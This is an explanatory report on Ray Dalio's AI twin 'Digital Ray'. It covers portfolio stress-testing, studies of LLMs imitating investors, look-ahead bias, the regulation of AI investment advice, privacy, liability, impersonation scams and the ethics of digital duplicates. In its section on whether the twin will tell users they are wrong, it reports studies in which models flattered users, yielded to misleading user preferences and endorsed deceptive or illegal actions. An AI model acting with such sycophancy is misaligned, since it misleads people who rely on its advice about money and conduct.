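Suppose a saver has $200,000, with 60% of it in AI shares, and asks the twin to stress-test the portfolio. It could reply that nobody can predict the future, that technology booms come in cycles and that diversification reduces risk. Dalio would agree with all of this, but the saver could have read it in his book, and after reading the reply still wouldn't know how much money was at risk.

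A useful reply would start with the possible losses. If the AI shares fall by half and everything else stays the same, the portfolio loses 30% (0.6 × 50%), or $60,000. The remaining $140,000 would have to grow by 43% to get back to $200,000.

| Fall in AI shares | Portfolio loss if the rest is unchanged | Portfolio loss if the rest falls 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% ($24,000) | 20% ($40,000) |
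| 50% | 30% ($60,000) | 38% ($76,000) |
| 80% | 48% ($96,000) | 56% ($112,000) |

The last column matters because the saver may assume the other $80,000 is safe. If that money is in a fund that tracks the whole stock market, the fund probably holds many of the same AI companies. Dalio made a related point at the online meeting, citing the dominance of AI companies as an example of how investors concentrate risk. If the saver also works for a technology company, they could lose their job and much of their savings in the same month.

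The reply should also explain what would change the decision. A saver who needs $150,000 for a house in two years can't afford a 30% loss, while one who is 30 years from retirement might be able to wait for a recovery. Someone who could bear losing at most 15% if AI shares halved should keep no more than 30% in them, again assuming the rest is unchanged. The twin could then ask the saver to write down in advance what would make them sell.

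Any careful adviser or general chatbot could do this arithmetic. Digital Ray would add something if it applied Dalio's reasoning about bubbles to this saver. It is unclear whether it would, because neither journalist who tested it reports asking it to criticise a portfolio they already held. The portfolios it designed for Krasnova were for imaginary scenarios.

### Can a public twin give anyone an edge?

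The strongest argument against expecting higher returns from Digital Ray comes from Dalio's own essay. He calls adding value in investing a zero-sum game, in which "what is widely known is of little value". All investors together own the market, so their average return before costs is the market's return. If the market returns 8% and half the money in it earns 10%, the other half earns 6%. In Singapore, Dalio said that beating the market requires decisions "better than random and better than the competition". A public twin gives competing investors the same advice. If it convinced enough people that a share was cheap, their buying would push up the price until the share was no longer cheap.

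The best reply to the zero-sum argument is that most savers don't need to beat other investors. If the saver cuts AI shares from 60% to 30% of the portfolio, a crash in them costs half as much, even if thousands of other people have read the same advice. Someone has to buy the shares, but the buyer may have a smaller stake or more time to recover, so both can be better off. The argument also doesn't apply to many of the questions about life and work for which Dalio first offered the twin.

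Another reply is that even if the method is public, the criteria each user develops with it are not. A reader commenting on Dalio's essay made this point with a comparison to chess. For about a decade after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a decent player with a chess program could beat the best programs playing alone, but eventually the human only made the play worse. The reader expects the partnership between human and computer to last longer in investing, because markets change as people learn their patterns and someone has to notice when the past has stopped being a good guide. Another reader, with 23 years in oil and gas, wrote that the most important decisions had no precedent to test, but that written principles still helped by showing which assumptions a decision depended on.

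These are good reasons to use a twin to learn about risk and examine one's own reasoning. But they imply that the advantage comes from what the user adds, and Dalio's advice to build one's own AI is more consistent with that view than with relying on his.

### Language models told to invest like famous investors

Researchers have tried to capture successful investors' methods in language models and measure the returns. In *GuruAgents*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose shares in the style of five people known for their stock-picking rules, including Warren Buffett and Benjamin Graham. Each prompt included the person's maxims or key ideas, tools for calculating financial ratios, and a scoring formula. In the Graham version, 25% of a company's score came from its ability to pay its short-term bills, and 20% each from its profit margin and its return on shareholders' money. Each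 version picked from the Nasdaq-100 and adjusted its portfolio every quarter from late 2023 to mid-2025.

The paper reports that the Buffett version grew by 42.2% a year, compared with 29.4% for the Nasdaq-100. The 42.2% is almost certainly a mistake, because the same table gives the Buffett version an average annual return of 26.0%, below the index's 28.3%, and compounding can't turn 26.0% into 42.2%. The growth rates of all five imitations are consistent with dividing the number of trading days by 365 instead of 252 to get the length of the test in years. With that corrected, the Buffett version grew by about 27.5% a year, slightly less than the Nasdaq-100 and slightly more than the S&P 500's 26.3%. The other four grew by roughly 13% to 21% a year, well behind both indexes.

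Even a genuine 42% would have been weak evidence that a model can reproduce an investor's judgement. The researchers wrote the scoring formulas, so they were partly testing those formulas, much as they would be if they tested Bridgewater's rule-based systems. The test covered only seven quarters, and the chosen investors were already famous for methods that had worked.

*Multimodal Financial Foundation Models (MFFMs)* (2025) describes a different imitation of Buffett, a small model fine-tuned on more than 25,000 questions and answers. It reports that the fine-tuned model's replies scored about 8.8% higher than the original model's on a measure of similarity to reference text. That score gives some indication of whether the model sounds like Buffett, but it doesn't measure whether the model's advice makes money.

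Imitating what a particular person buys is harder than imitating how they talk. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) compares models' predictions with the trades of individual investors. The models captured roughly how inclined a person was to trade, but assuming that recent activity would continue was hard to beat. They did worse at predicting whether the person would buy or sell, and which assets. Two investors who trade equally often can hold very different portfolios, so a twin could match Dalio's general caution but pick different assets and lose money when he profits.

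### Why a backtest can flatter a language model

Kim and colleagues avoided look-ahead bias, a common problem with backtests, by starting theirs after GPT-4o's training data ended. If someone asks a current model whether to hold airline shares as of January 2020, the model has already been trained on text about the pandemic that soon grounded most flights.

A model can seem skilled at predicting share prices if it has memorized even some of the outcomes. Suppose it has memorized whether a share rose or fell in 30% of cases and is right half the time in the rest. It will be right in 65% of cases overall (30% + half of 70%), which would be an impressive record for an investor. On events after its training ended, it would be right only half the time.

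Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, developed a way to weaken the influence of remembered outcomes on a model's answers and applied it to five fairly small models trading shares of five very large companies. For the most affected model, the average correction to its return in the period covered by its training was −67.1%. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) also attributes a "non-trivial share" of models' apparent forecasting ability to memory, but does not conclude that the forecasts are useless. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites earlier work in which much of the models' advantage over the market disappeared once researchers controlled for look-ahead bias and survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that lasted.

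The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) reports that some researchers hide company names and dates from the model they are testing so that it can't recognise the case. This would be difficult with Digital Ray, because its documents probably include Dalio's accounts of past crises, written when he knew how they had ended. If a user asked how it would have invested in 2007, it might repeat what Dalio later said he had got right. A fairer test would record its advice now, with the date, and compare the results with those of a simple index fund several years later.

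### Does AI advice improve financial decisions?

No experiment appears to have measured whether people make better decisions after consulting Digital Ray. Studies of other chatbots show that their advice can help a great deal, but also that people follow bad advice.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment with 3,700 participants, who acted as investors, advisers or banks. Investors first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

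For someone investing 45 units each time, the first fund is better, because (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. For someone investing 100 units, the second is better, by 91.2 to 89.2. The index multiplies both results equally, so the right choice doesn't depend on what the market does or how much risk a person likes.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The share was 87% among those who consulted a GPT-5 mini chatbot that the researchers had told to promote the better fund, and 34% when they had told it to promote the worse one. Human advisers without professional experience, who earned a bonus for steering people the same way, had less influence. With them, 80% of investors chose well when steered toward the better fund and 49% when steered toward the worse one. When the researchers asked the model directly which fund was better, it was right 99% of the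 time, so it could have given nearly everyone good advice if its instructions had allowed it.

The benefit is less clear for most investment questions, which have no single right answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw one of two portfolios generated by 2024 AI models, one riskier than the other, and could revise their choices. About 81% did, and nearly all of them moved towards the advice, on average about halfway.

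Around 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation had put 70% in risky products and the other 30%, the two groups would have ended up about 15 percentage points apart. The recommendation people saw changed how much risk they took, but had no detectable effect on their expected return for a given amount of risk. Adding a short explanation didn't detectably change how closely people followed the advice, although Dalio puts great weight on giving reasons.

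Personal financial advice also depends on getting the facts about the person right. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people at a university to play investors with set preferences, such as steady dividends. Each person talked to a chatbot built on a small model and then ranked four shares. The researchers correlated these rankings with an expert's.

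The average correlation was 0.11 with a chatbot that had no information about the investor's preferences. It rose to 0.48 when the chatbot had correctly identified most of them, but fell to −0.23 when it hadn't, which means people then tended to prefer the wrong shares. The chatbots did worst with the investor who wanted risky, undervalued companies, partly because participants confused financial terms and gave contradictory answers. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but a user who misdescribes their situation could still mislead it.

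*AI Financial Advice* (2026) is more encouraging about general-purpose models. It finds that their advice broadly agrees with economists' standard theory of how people should save and invest over a lifetime, but varies with what users write. This matters for the saver with 60% in AI shares, who might ask which AI company to buy next without mentioning that holding.

### Will it tell users they are wrong?

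A stress test is useful only if the reply can contradict the user, but language models tend to agree with users or flatter them (sycophancy). *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested what happens when people discuss a mistaken belief about money with GPT-4o. Participants rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions from −100 to 100, and the researchers then focused on the one each person believed most strongly.

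When the researchers instructed the model to correct the misconception, people's belief in it fell by about 49 points more than in a group that did an unrelated task. Instructing the model only to discuss the misconception produced no detectable improvement. In the discussion group, 27.6% of people strengthened their belief in the misconception by at least five points, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task.

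The instruction may not explain the whole difference, because only the group whose model tried to correct them had a conversation of several turns. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of that group, partly for writing too few relevant messages, but only 1% of the discussion group. Even so, the result suggests that discussing an investment doesn't necessarily test it. A user of Digital Ray would do better to ask for the strongest case against a plan than to ask what it thinks.

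Personal details can make a model less critical. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions with known answers about company accounts, then added invented information about the user's beliefs and preferences that pointed to a wrong answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the influence of the preferences in only about a quarter of its answers. Its accuracy didn't fall when a user simply told it that its answer was wrong.

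The invented preferences were designed to mislead, so ordinary ones would probably do less harm. Newer models may also resist them better. But Digital Ray can save information about its users, with their permission. Knowing that the saver has $120,000 in AI shares and needs the money in two years should improve its reply, but its criticism could be weaker if it has also saved the saver's certainty that AI shares will recover. Someone who wants a second opinion could turn personalisation off and give only the facts.

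Sycophancy doesn't always make advice harmful, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the model disproportionately offered points that supported those leanings. Most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed beforehand had predicted the opposite. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect, but the information in its advice generally outweighed the flattery.

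The danger may be greater in personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday advice, including disputes between people. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the experiments had more than 2,400 participants, and the models tested endorsed an average of 47% of a set of deceptive, immoral or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Dalio says testers rate the twin higher on life and work than on markets, but users may rate a conversation about a quarrel with a colleague highly because the twin takes their side.

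Dalio is known for blunt criticism, so a faithful twin should be less sycophantic than most chatbots. Neither journalist reports testing whether Digital Ray would object to a bad plan.

### Do a famous name and a familiar voice increase trust?

A twin's name can make people trust it more even if its advice is no better. *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments comparing customer-service avatars that performed equally well. People considered an avatar that looked like a celebrity more capable, benevolent and trustworthy, and they reacted less negatively when it made mistakes. This happened whether a person or an AI controlled the avatar. If the same is true of Digital Ray, users might more readily excuse it than an unnamed chatbot for producing a portfolio that adds up to 110%.

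Dalio is both famous and known for his expertise. *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase* (Qi, Wang and Tang, 2026) found that celebrity twins influenced shoppers mainly through emotional trust, while twins of experts also increased trust in the twin's competence. But when the avatars seemed less intelligent, realistic ones that didn't represent a known person earned more emotional trust, so a famous identity may not help a twin that gives poor answers.

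There is less evidence that a familiar voice has this effect. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 17 students, who heard a copy of their lecturer's voice, and a later study of 65 people, who heard a copy of the voice of an online creator they followed. Participants rated the real person from memory, then rated an animated character that used either the copied voice or an unfamiliar one. In the larger study, the familiar voice brought the character's ratings closer to the real person's on extraversion, but not detectably on trust, competence or likability.

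Many participants found the character's face stiff, which may have distracted them from the voice. The character also didn't claim to be the person whose voice it used, whereas Digital Ray answers as Dalio. His voice might therefore have more influence than these results suggest, especially on someone who has listened to his interviews for years.

The style of financial advice may affect how people judge it more than the label naming its source. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults advice written in the style of an AI, a certified planner or an online community. They kept the recommendation and main reasons the same and made the label correct, missing or wrong. An expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable, but style had broader effects on how people judged the advice and its safety. People preferred the expert style even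 without a label. A twin that reproduces Dalio's confident explanations could therefore gain trust from his style as well as his name, even when it misreports his views.

People may also prefer an adviser who serves them less well. Takayanagi and colleagues gave one version of their chatbot an extroverted personality and another a conscientious one. Participants' rankings agreed less with the expert's after they talked to the extroverted version (0.12 compared with 0.26), though with only 31 people that difference could be chance. Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted version again (an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9). The extroverted version used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks of the shares.

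## Who answers for what it says, now and after Dalio's death?

US law puts duties on people and companies, not on programs, so a user who loses money by following Digital Ray would have to seek compensation from Dalio or the company that runs it. What they owe the user depends partly on whether the twin's replies count as investment advice, because giving such advice is regulated.

### When is a reply investment advice?

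The *Investment Advisers Act of 1940* defines an investment adviser as a person or company that, "for compensation", is in the business of advising others on what securities are worth or whether to buy or sell them. Advisers must usually register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or with a state. They also have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own.

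The Act's list of securities includes shares and bonds but not gold bars, and Congress excluded anyone who advises only on US government debt. A service that recommended only gold bars and Treasury bonds would therefore fall outside the Act, but Digital Ray has also recommended shares.

Congress also excluded publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court had to decide how far this exclusion reached. While running a registered advisory firm, Christopher Lowe was convicted of several offences, including misappropriating a client's money and stealing from a bank. The SEC revoked the firm's registration in 1981 because of these convictions. Lowe kept publishing newsletters, the main one with 3,000 to 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him.

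The Court let him publish. Justice Stevens wrote that Congress had meant to regulate people who provide "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", whether in speech or in writing. Lowe recommended particular shares, but every subscriber read the same text, regardless of their own portfolio. The Court also required a publication to be disinterested rather than promotional, and to appear regularly rather than in response to market events. Three of the eight justices who took part agreed with the result, but they thought that the Act did cover Lowe and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevented the SEC from stopping him.

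Digital Ray doesn't fit neatly within the publishers' exclusion, because it has no issues or publication dates and writes each reply for one person. But the operator could argue that everyone has access to the same body of Dalio's views, and that asking questions is only a way of searching it.

Lowe also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial judge barred him from giving subscribers information by phone, by individual letter or in person. Lowe did not challenge the ban on a hotline for personalised advice, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. A spoken conversation with Digital Ray is more like that hotline than like the newsletter.

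### Three questions from one saver

Suppose a saver asks the twin how to think about risk, and it recommends holding investments that do well in different conditions. The recommendation names no security and would suit almost any reader. Even the appeals court that ruled against Lowe accepted that he could publish his opinions on interest rates or the likelihood of war.

The saver then asks for a portfolio that could withstand high inflation and gets a list of percentages, like the ones the twin gave Krasnova. The list would be impersonal in a newsletter, but here the saver has chosen the scenario, even though the reply still takes no account of the saver's finances. A federal court in New York considered a related question in August 2024, in a case against the investment website Seeking Alpha. According to the legal analysis in Mondaq (2024), the court looked beyond "surface-level customization"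 to whether the site really gave personal advice. On that analysis, the decision offers some reassurance to subscription sites with customisable features, but providers of model portfolios should remain careful.

The percentages could still count as advice about securities, even without company names. The appeals court in Lowe's case left open whether the SEC could bar him from recommending groups of shares, such as airlines. SEC staff have long taken the view that recommending percentages for different types of investment can count as such advice.

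Finally, the saver writes: "I'm 58, I have $200,000, I still owe $60,000 on my house, and I want to retire in four years." The twin recommends paying off the mortgage and putting $80,000 into inflation-linked bonds, $40,000 into a share fund and $20,000 into gold. This allocation is tailored to one person's needs, and the Court said the Act was meant to regulate that kind of advice. If the operator is paid, it would have trouble arguing that it is only a publisher.

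A conversation can move from the scenario to the saver's own money in a single message. The saver might not notice the change if the twin adjusted a portfolio using facts it had saved weeks earlier. Dalio's invitation to "stress-test your own perspective", quoted by IBTimes UK, also encourages people to describe their own plans. The twin told Krasnova it declined to give personalised financial advice, which suggests its developers want to avoid this kind of reply. Neither she nor Fortune's reporter mentions testing the refusal with a full account of their own finances.

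The definition also requires compensation. Dalio has announced no price for the twin, and if its operator gets no benefit from it at all, even the reply about the mortgage falls outside the definition. But SEC staff interpret "compensation" to include any economic benefit, and a free twin could help sell Dalio's books or other products. It is unclear whether that would be enough, how the twin uses the facts it saves, and whether its operator is registered as an adviser.

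How the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled. The law firm Stradley Ronon's *ChatGPT Is My Investment Adviser* leaves open whether the provider of an AI that produces advice is an adviser, a protected publisher or something closer to a calculator maker. According to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*, an SEC director named Daly included "Would it require registration as an investment adviser?" among the questions that a firm's AI model may raise. In June 2026, members of Congress Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC for its views on investment advice from AI agents. They were mainly concerned about brokers that let agents trade for customers, and Digital Ray is not known to make trades.

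### What happens to the conversations?

A search found no terms of use or privacy policy specific to Digital Ray, so its operator, disclaimers and rules on users' data remain unknown. Dalio hasn't said whether the operator keeps the recording of a voice conversation when the user chooses not to save a transcript, whether staff read the chats, or how long they are stored.

PRIOS, one of the two companies that may run the twin, has published privacy policies for its other services. PRIOS's *Privacy Policy* (2020) covers any website or app that links to it. In it, PRIOS promises not to sell personal information, to delete it within 90 days after a user closes an account, and to delete accounts left inactive for two years. The company also reserves the right to infer people's strengths and weaknesses from the ratings they receive. PRIOS's *Privacy Policy* (2021) adds that people who use a service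 through their employer's account give the employer access to their data. Both policies predate Digital Ray, and nothing shows that either applies to it.

The current terms for PrinciplesUs, a different PRIOS product, show what to look for when signing up to a service like Digital Ray, though they don't apply to Digital Ray itself. PRIOS warns PrinciplesUs subscribers that AI replies may be wrong and are not financial, career or psychological advice, and makes subscribers solely responsible for how they use the replies. Outside AI companies may process what subscribers write. PRIOS can train models on prompts and replies after removing identifying details, but needs consent to use them in identifiable form.

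Removing names does not always hide who wrote something. If a user tells a chatbot that they run the only bakery in a small town and suspect their business partner of stealing, anyone who knows the town could identify them both. Someone asking Digital Ray about a problem like this would be wise to leave out such details until they have read its terms.

### Can a company blame its chatbot?

A Canadian tribunal rejected this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which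 it called remarkable. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind American courts. In the US state of Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) ruled for the company, partly because it warned users about mistakes and partly because the journalist who received the false statement had not believed it.

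If Digital Ray told users that they could cancel a subscription when they could not, the case would closely resemble Air Canada's. The operator could also have checked whether a statement about Dalio's opinions was true. But if the twin forecast a rise in gold and the price fell, a user would find it much harder to prove that the operator had been careless, because competent human forecasters are often wrong. Warnings could protect the operator, as they helped to protect OpenAI. But Fortune reported that Dalio has publicly said the twin "doesn't hallucinate", and a user's lawyer could argue that this encouraged people to rely on it, regardless of the small print.

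### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, including to companies outside the EU that offer their systems there. Someone who visits a website called Digital Ray and talks to an "AI twin" probably needs no further notice. People would need to be told if the twin phoned them or answered Dalio's messages on LinkedIn.

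Article 50 also requires providers to mark artificial audio in a form that software can detect. This matters because the twin imitates Dalio's voice, and a user could record a reply and post it as a clip of Dalio. Listeners would have no website or product name to warn them, but software might still detect the mark. Amendments to the Act have given systems already on the market more time to add these marks, but have not removed the duty to inform users.

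American rules vary by state. A California law in force since 2019, for example, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

### Fake Dalios

Scammers were using Dalio's name before he offered the public a twin. In *I checked out this fake Ray Dalio Instagram investing scam*, Raines describes following an advertisement with a real photograph of Dalio and a boast about predicting a rise in Nvidia's shares. It led to a WhatsApp chat with "Emme Osborne", who described Dalio as a partner in her firm. She recommended buying Palantir shares and asked for proof of purchase. Raines would have to sign an agreement after a 65-day trial, and Osborne promised VIP customers returns of at least 80% a month. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $1.16 million in a year.

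The scammers had also impersonated Mike Boroughs, a real financial planner, who had already warned about them on LinkedIn. Boroughs believed that such groups build trust with ordinary tips, then persuade members to buy a rarely traded share so that the scammers can sell their own at a higher price. The scam Raines describes needed only a photograph and someone to answer messages. An AI imitation of Dalio's voice could make the next one more convincing.

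In an undated fraud warning, Principles tells readers that Dalio communicates only through his official Twitter, LinkedIn and Facebook accounts and never asks the public to invest. People could therefore assume that any "Ray Dalio" who offered a private conversation was a fake. Digital Ray, which the warning doesn't mention, has made that test less reliable, because a message that reads "chat with Ray's new AI twin about your savings" now describes something close to a real product.

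An official twin can also help people spot fakes, as long as they can find its address. If they know that the real twin declines to recommend particular shares, a "Digital Ray" that recommends one should make them suspicious. No study found for this report has tested which effect is stronger. Dalio could make fakes easier to spot by adding the twin's address and official apps to the fraud warning, with a promise that the twin will never ask for money or suggest moving to WhatsApp.

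The scam Raines describes would be illegal under ordinary fraud law. In October 2026, the SEC's head of enforcement said its lawyers are looking for people who use AI to dupe others on social media, among other frauds, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. Catching the people responsible is harder, since they can work from abroad under false names.

Copying someone without trying to steal money is a separate legal problem. Fortune contrasts Dalio, who agreed to his twin, with the actress Scarlett Johansson. She had declined to voice ChatGPT and later heard it use a voice that she and others thought sounded like hers. OpenAI said it had hired another actor and never meant the voice to resemble Johansson's, but it stopped using the voice.

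In the US, protection comes mostly from state law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's name, likeness and voice, including simulations of the voice. It can also apply to companies whose tools are mainly for making unauthorised copies. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would create a national right to control digital replicas of one's voice and appearance. These rules give Dalio a claim against someone who copies him without permission, but they do little for a user misinformed by his authorised copy.

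### When Dalio changes his mind, or dies

A twin built from past statements is accurate only while the person still agrees with them. If Dalio turned against gold in one interview after recommending it in 40, a search of the twin's documents could still return only the old passages. The developers have to add his latest remarks and also mark which earlier opinions he has abandoned. Sometimes only Dalio can tell them. If he recommends holding less gold than before, he might have changed his mind about it, or he might only be responding to a rise in its price.

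The twin can also mislead users if Dalio stops believing something without announcing it, as people often do, because it would go on repeating his old view. Today a user can at least compare its answer with his latest post, and Dalio checks some answers by hand.

Both safeguards end when Dalio dies. Fortune points out that a twin that outlived him would have no current content to analyse the outlook with. His published statements about the twin include no plan for running it after his death.

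After Dalio's death, his heirs or the operator could stop updating the twin. In 2045 it could still explain what he thought about debt in 2026, but it should decline to comment on the latest budget. They could instead keep giving it news so that it applied his principles to events he never saw. That would be more useful to someone deciding what to do with their savings, but its new opinions would be guesses that nobody could check with him. Moving the twin to a newer language model might also change its answers to old questions, even though Dalio's own views could no longer change.

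Dalio writes that he eventually wants to "go quiet", but the twin would let others keep producing statements in his name. They could also shut it down. He could settle this in advance by deciding who may run the twin, whether it may discuss new events or advertise products, and when it should shut down.

If Dalio leaves no instructions, the law that applies will vary by state. California lets heirs control the commercial use of a famous person's name, voice and likeness for 70 years after death, and New York does so for 40 years if the person lived there when they died. Some states have no such statute. These rights protect the heirs' control more than the dead person's wishes, so an heir who wanted the income could license a twin that Dalio would have disliked. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, has publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father,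 which she said he would not have wanted.

### Should anyone make a copy of a living person?

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call programs like Digital Ray "digital duplicates", meaning partial recreations of real people that can act with some independence. In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), they propose conditions under which making and using one is acceptable. The person must have given informed consent to the copy and its continuing use, and the copy must do at least some good. People who deal with it must know what it is, and its makers must take suitable steps to reduce the risks. It must not be used where a real person's presence is required.

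Digital Ray meets part of this test, because Dalio wanted the twin and its name makes clear that it is a digital twin. He has disclosed too little about its safeguards for outsiders to judge them. His consent is also complicated, because he couldn't foresee what the twin would tell people and can't withdraw his agreement after he dies.

The condition about real presence depends on what the user wants. Someone choosing between two job offers may need only good questions and a useful principle. Someone who wants a mentor may also want a person who remembers them, worries about them and will recommend them to an employer. Digital Ray can save facts about a user, but it can't put its own reputation behind that user.

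In another paper, *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), Danaher and Nyholm ask whether copies could make people less scarce and therefore less valuable. A copy might also let someone do more good, as Dalio hopes his will, because his hours are limited and the twin can talk to thousands of people at once. In a reply, Cristina Voinea and colleagues (2024) introduce the idea of "relational scarcity" and consider how duplicates would affect the value of relationships. For example, an hour of Dalio's time is valuable partly because he could have spent it with someone else, so giving it shows that he takes the other person seriously. An hour with the twin takes none of his time, so it doesn't show this, even if the advice is identical.

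The best argument for preserving someone's thinking this way is that books can't answer questions. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that if you ask a written text what it means, it only repeats the same words. A reader of *Principles* who doesn't see how a rule applies to a family business is unlikely ever to meet Dalio and ask him. A twin can restate the rule, apply it to the reader's case and respond to objections. It may also keep an unusual way of thinking in use after its author's death, when those ideas would otherwise survive mainly in summaries.

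But Socrates' complaint also points to an advantage of books, which is that their words stay the author's own. A twin gives new answers that Dalio never gave, and over time people may lose track of which opinions he held and which a program produced for him. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who had helped researchers test a model of himself, worried about a broader loss of trust. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), he argued that making artificial people who can pass for real ones should be a crime. He died in April 2024, so he can no longer say whether a new answer from a model of him is right.

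Dennett's objection is weaker against a twin that tells users it is software, but the confusion about authorship remains. Developers could reduce it by marking which parts of a reply are quotations and which are inferences, and by dating the quotations. A user who asked about gold in 2045 would then see that Dalio's recommendation to hold about 15% of a portfolio in gold dated from October 2025, and that anything about the price in 2045 came from the program.
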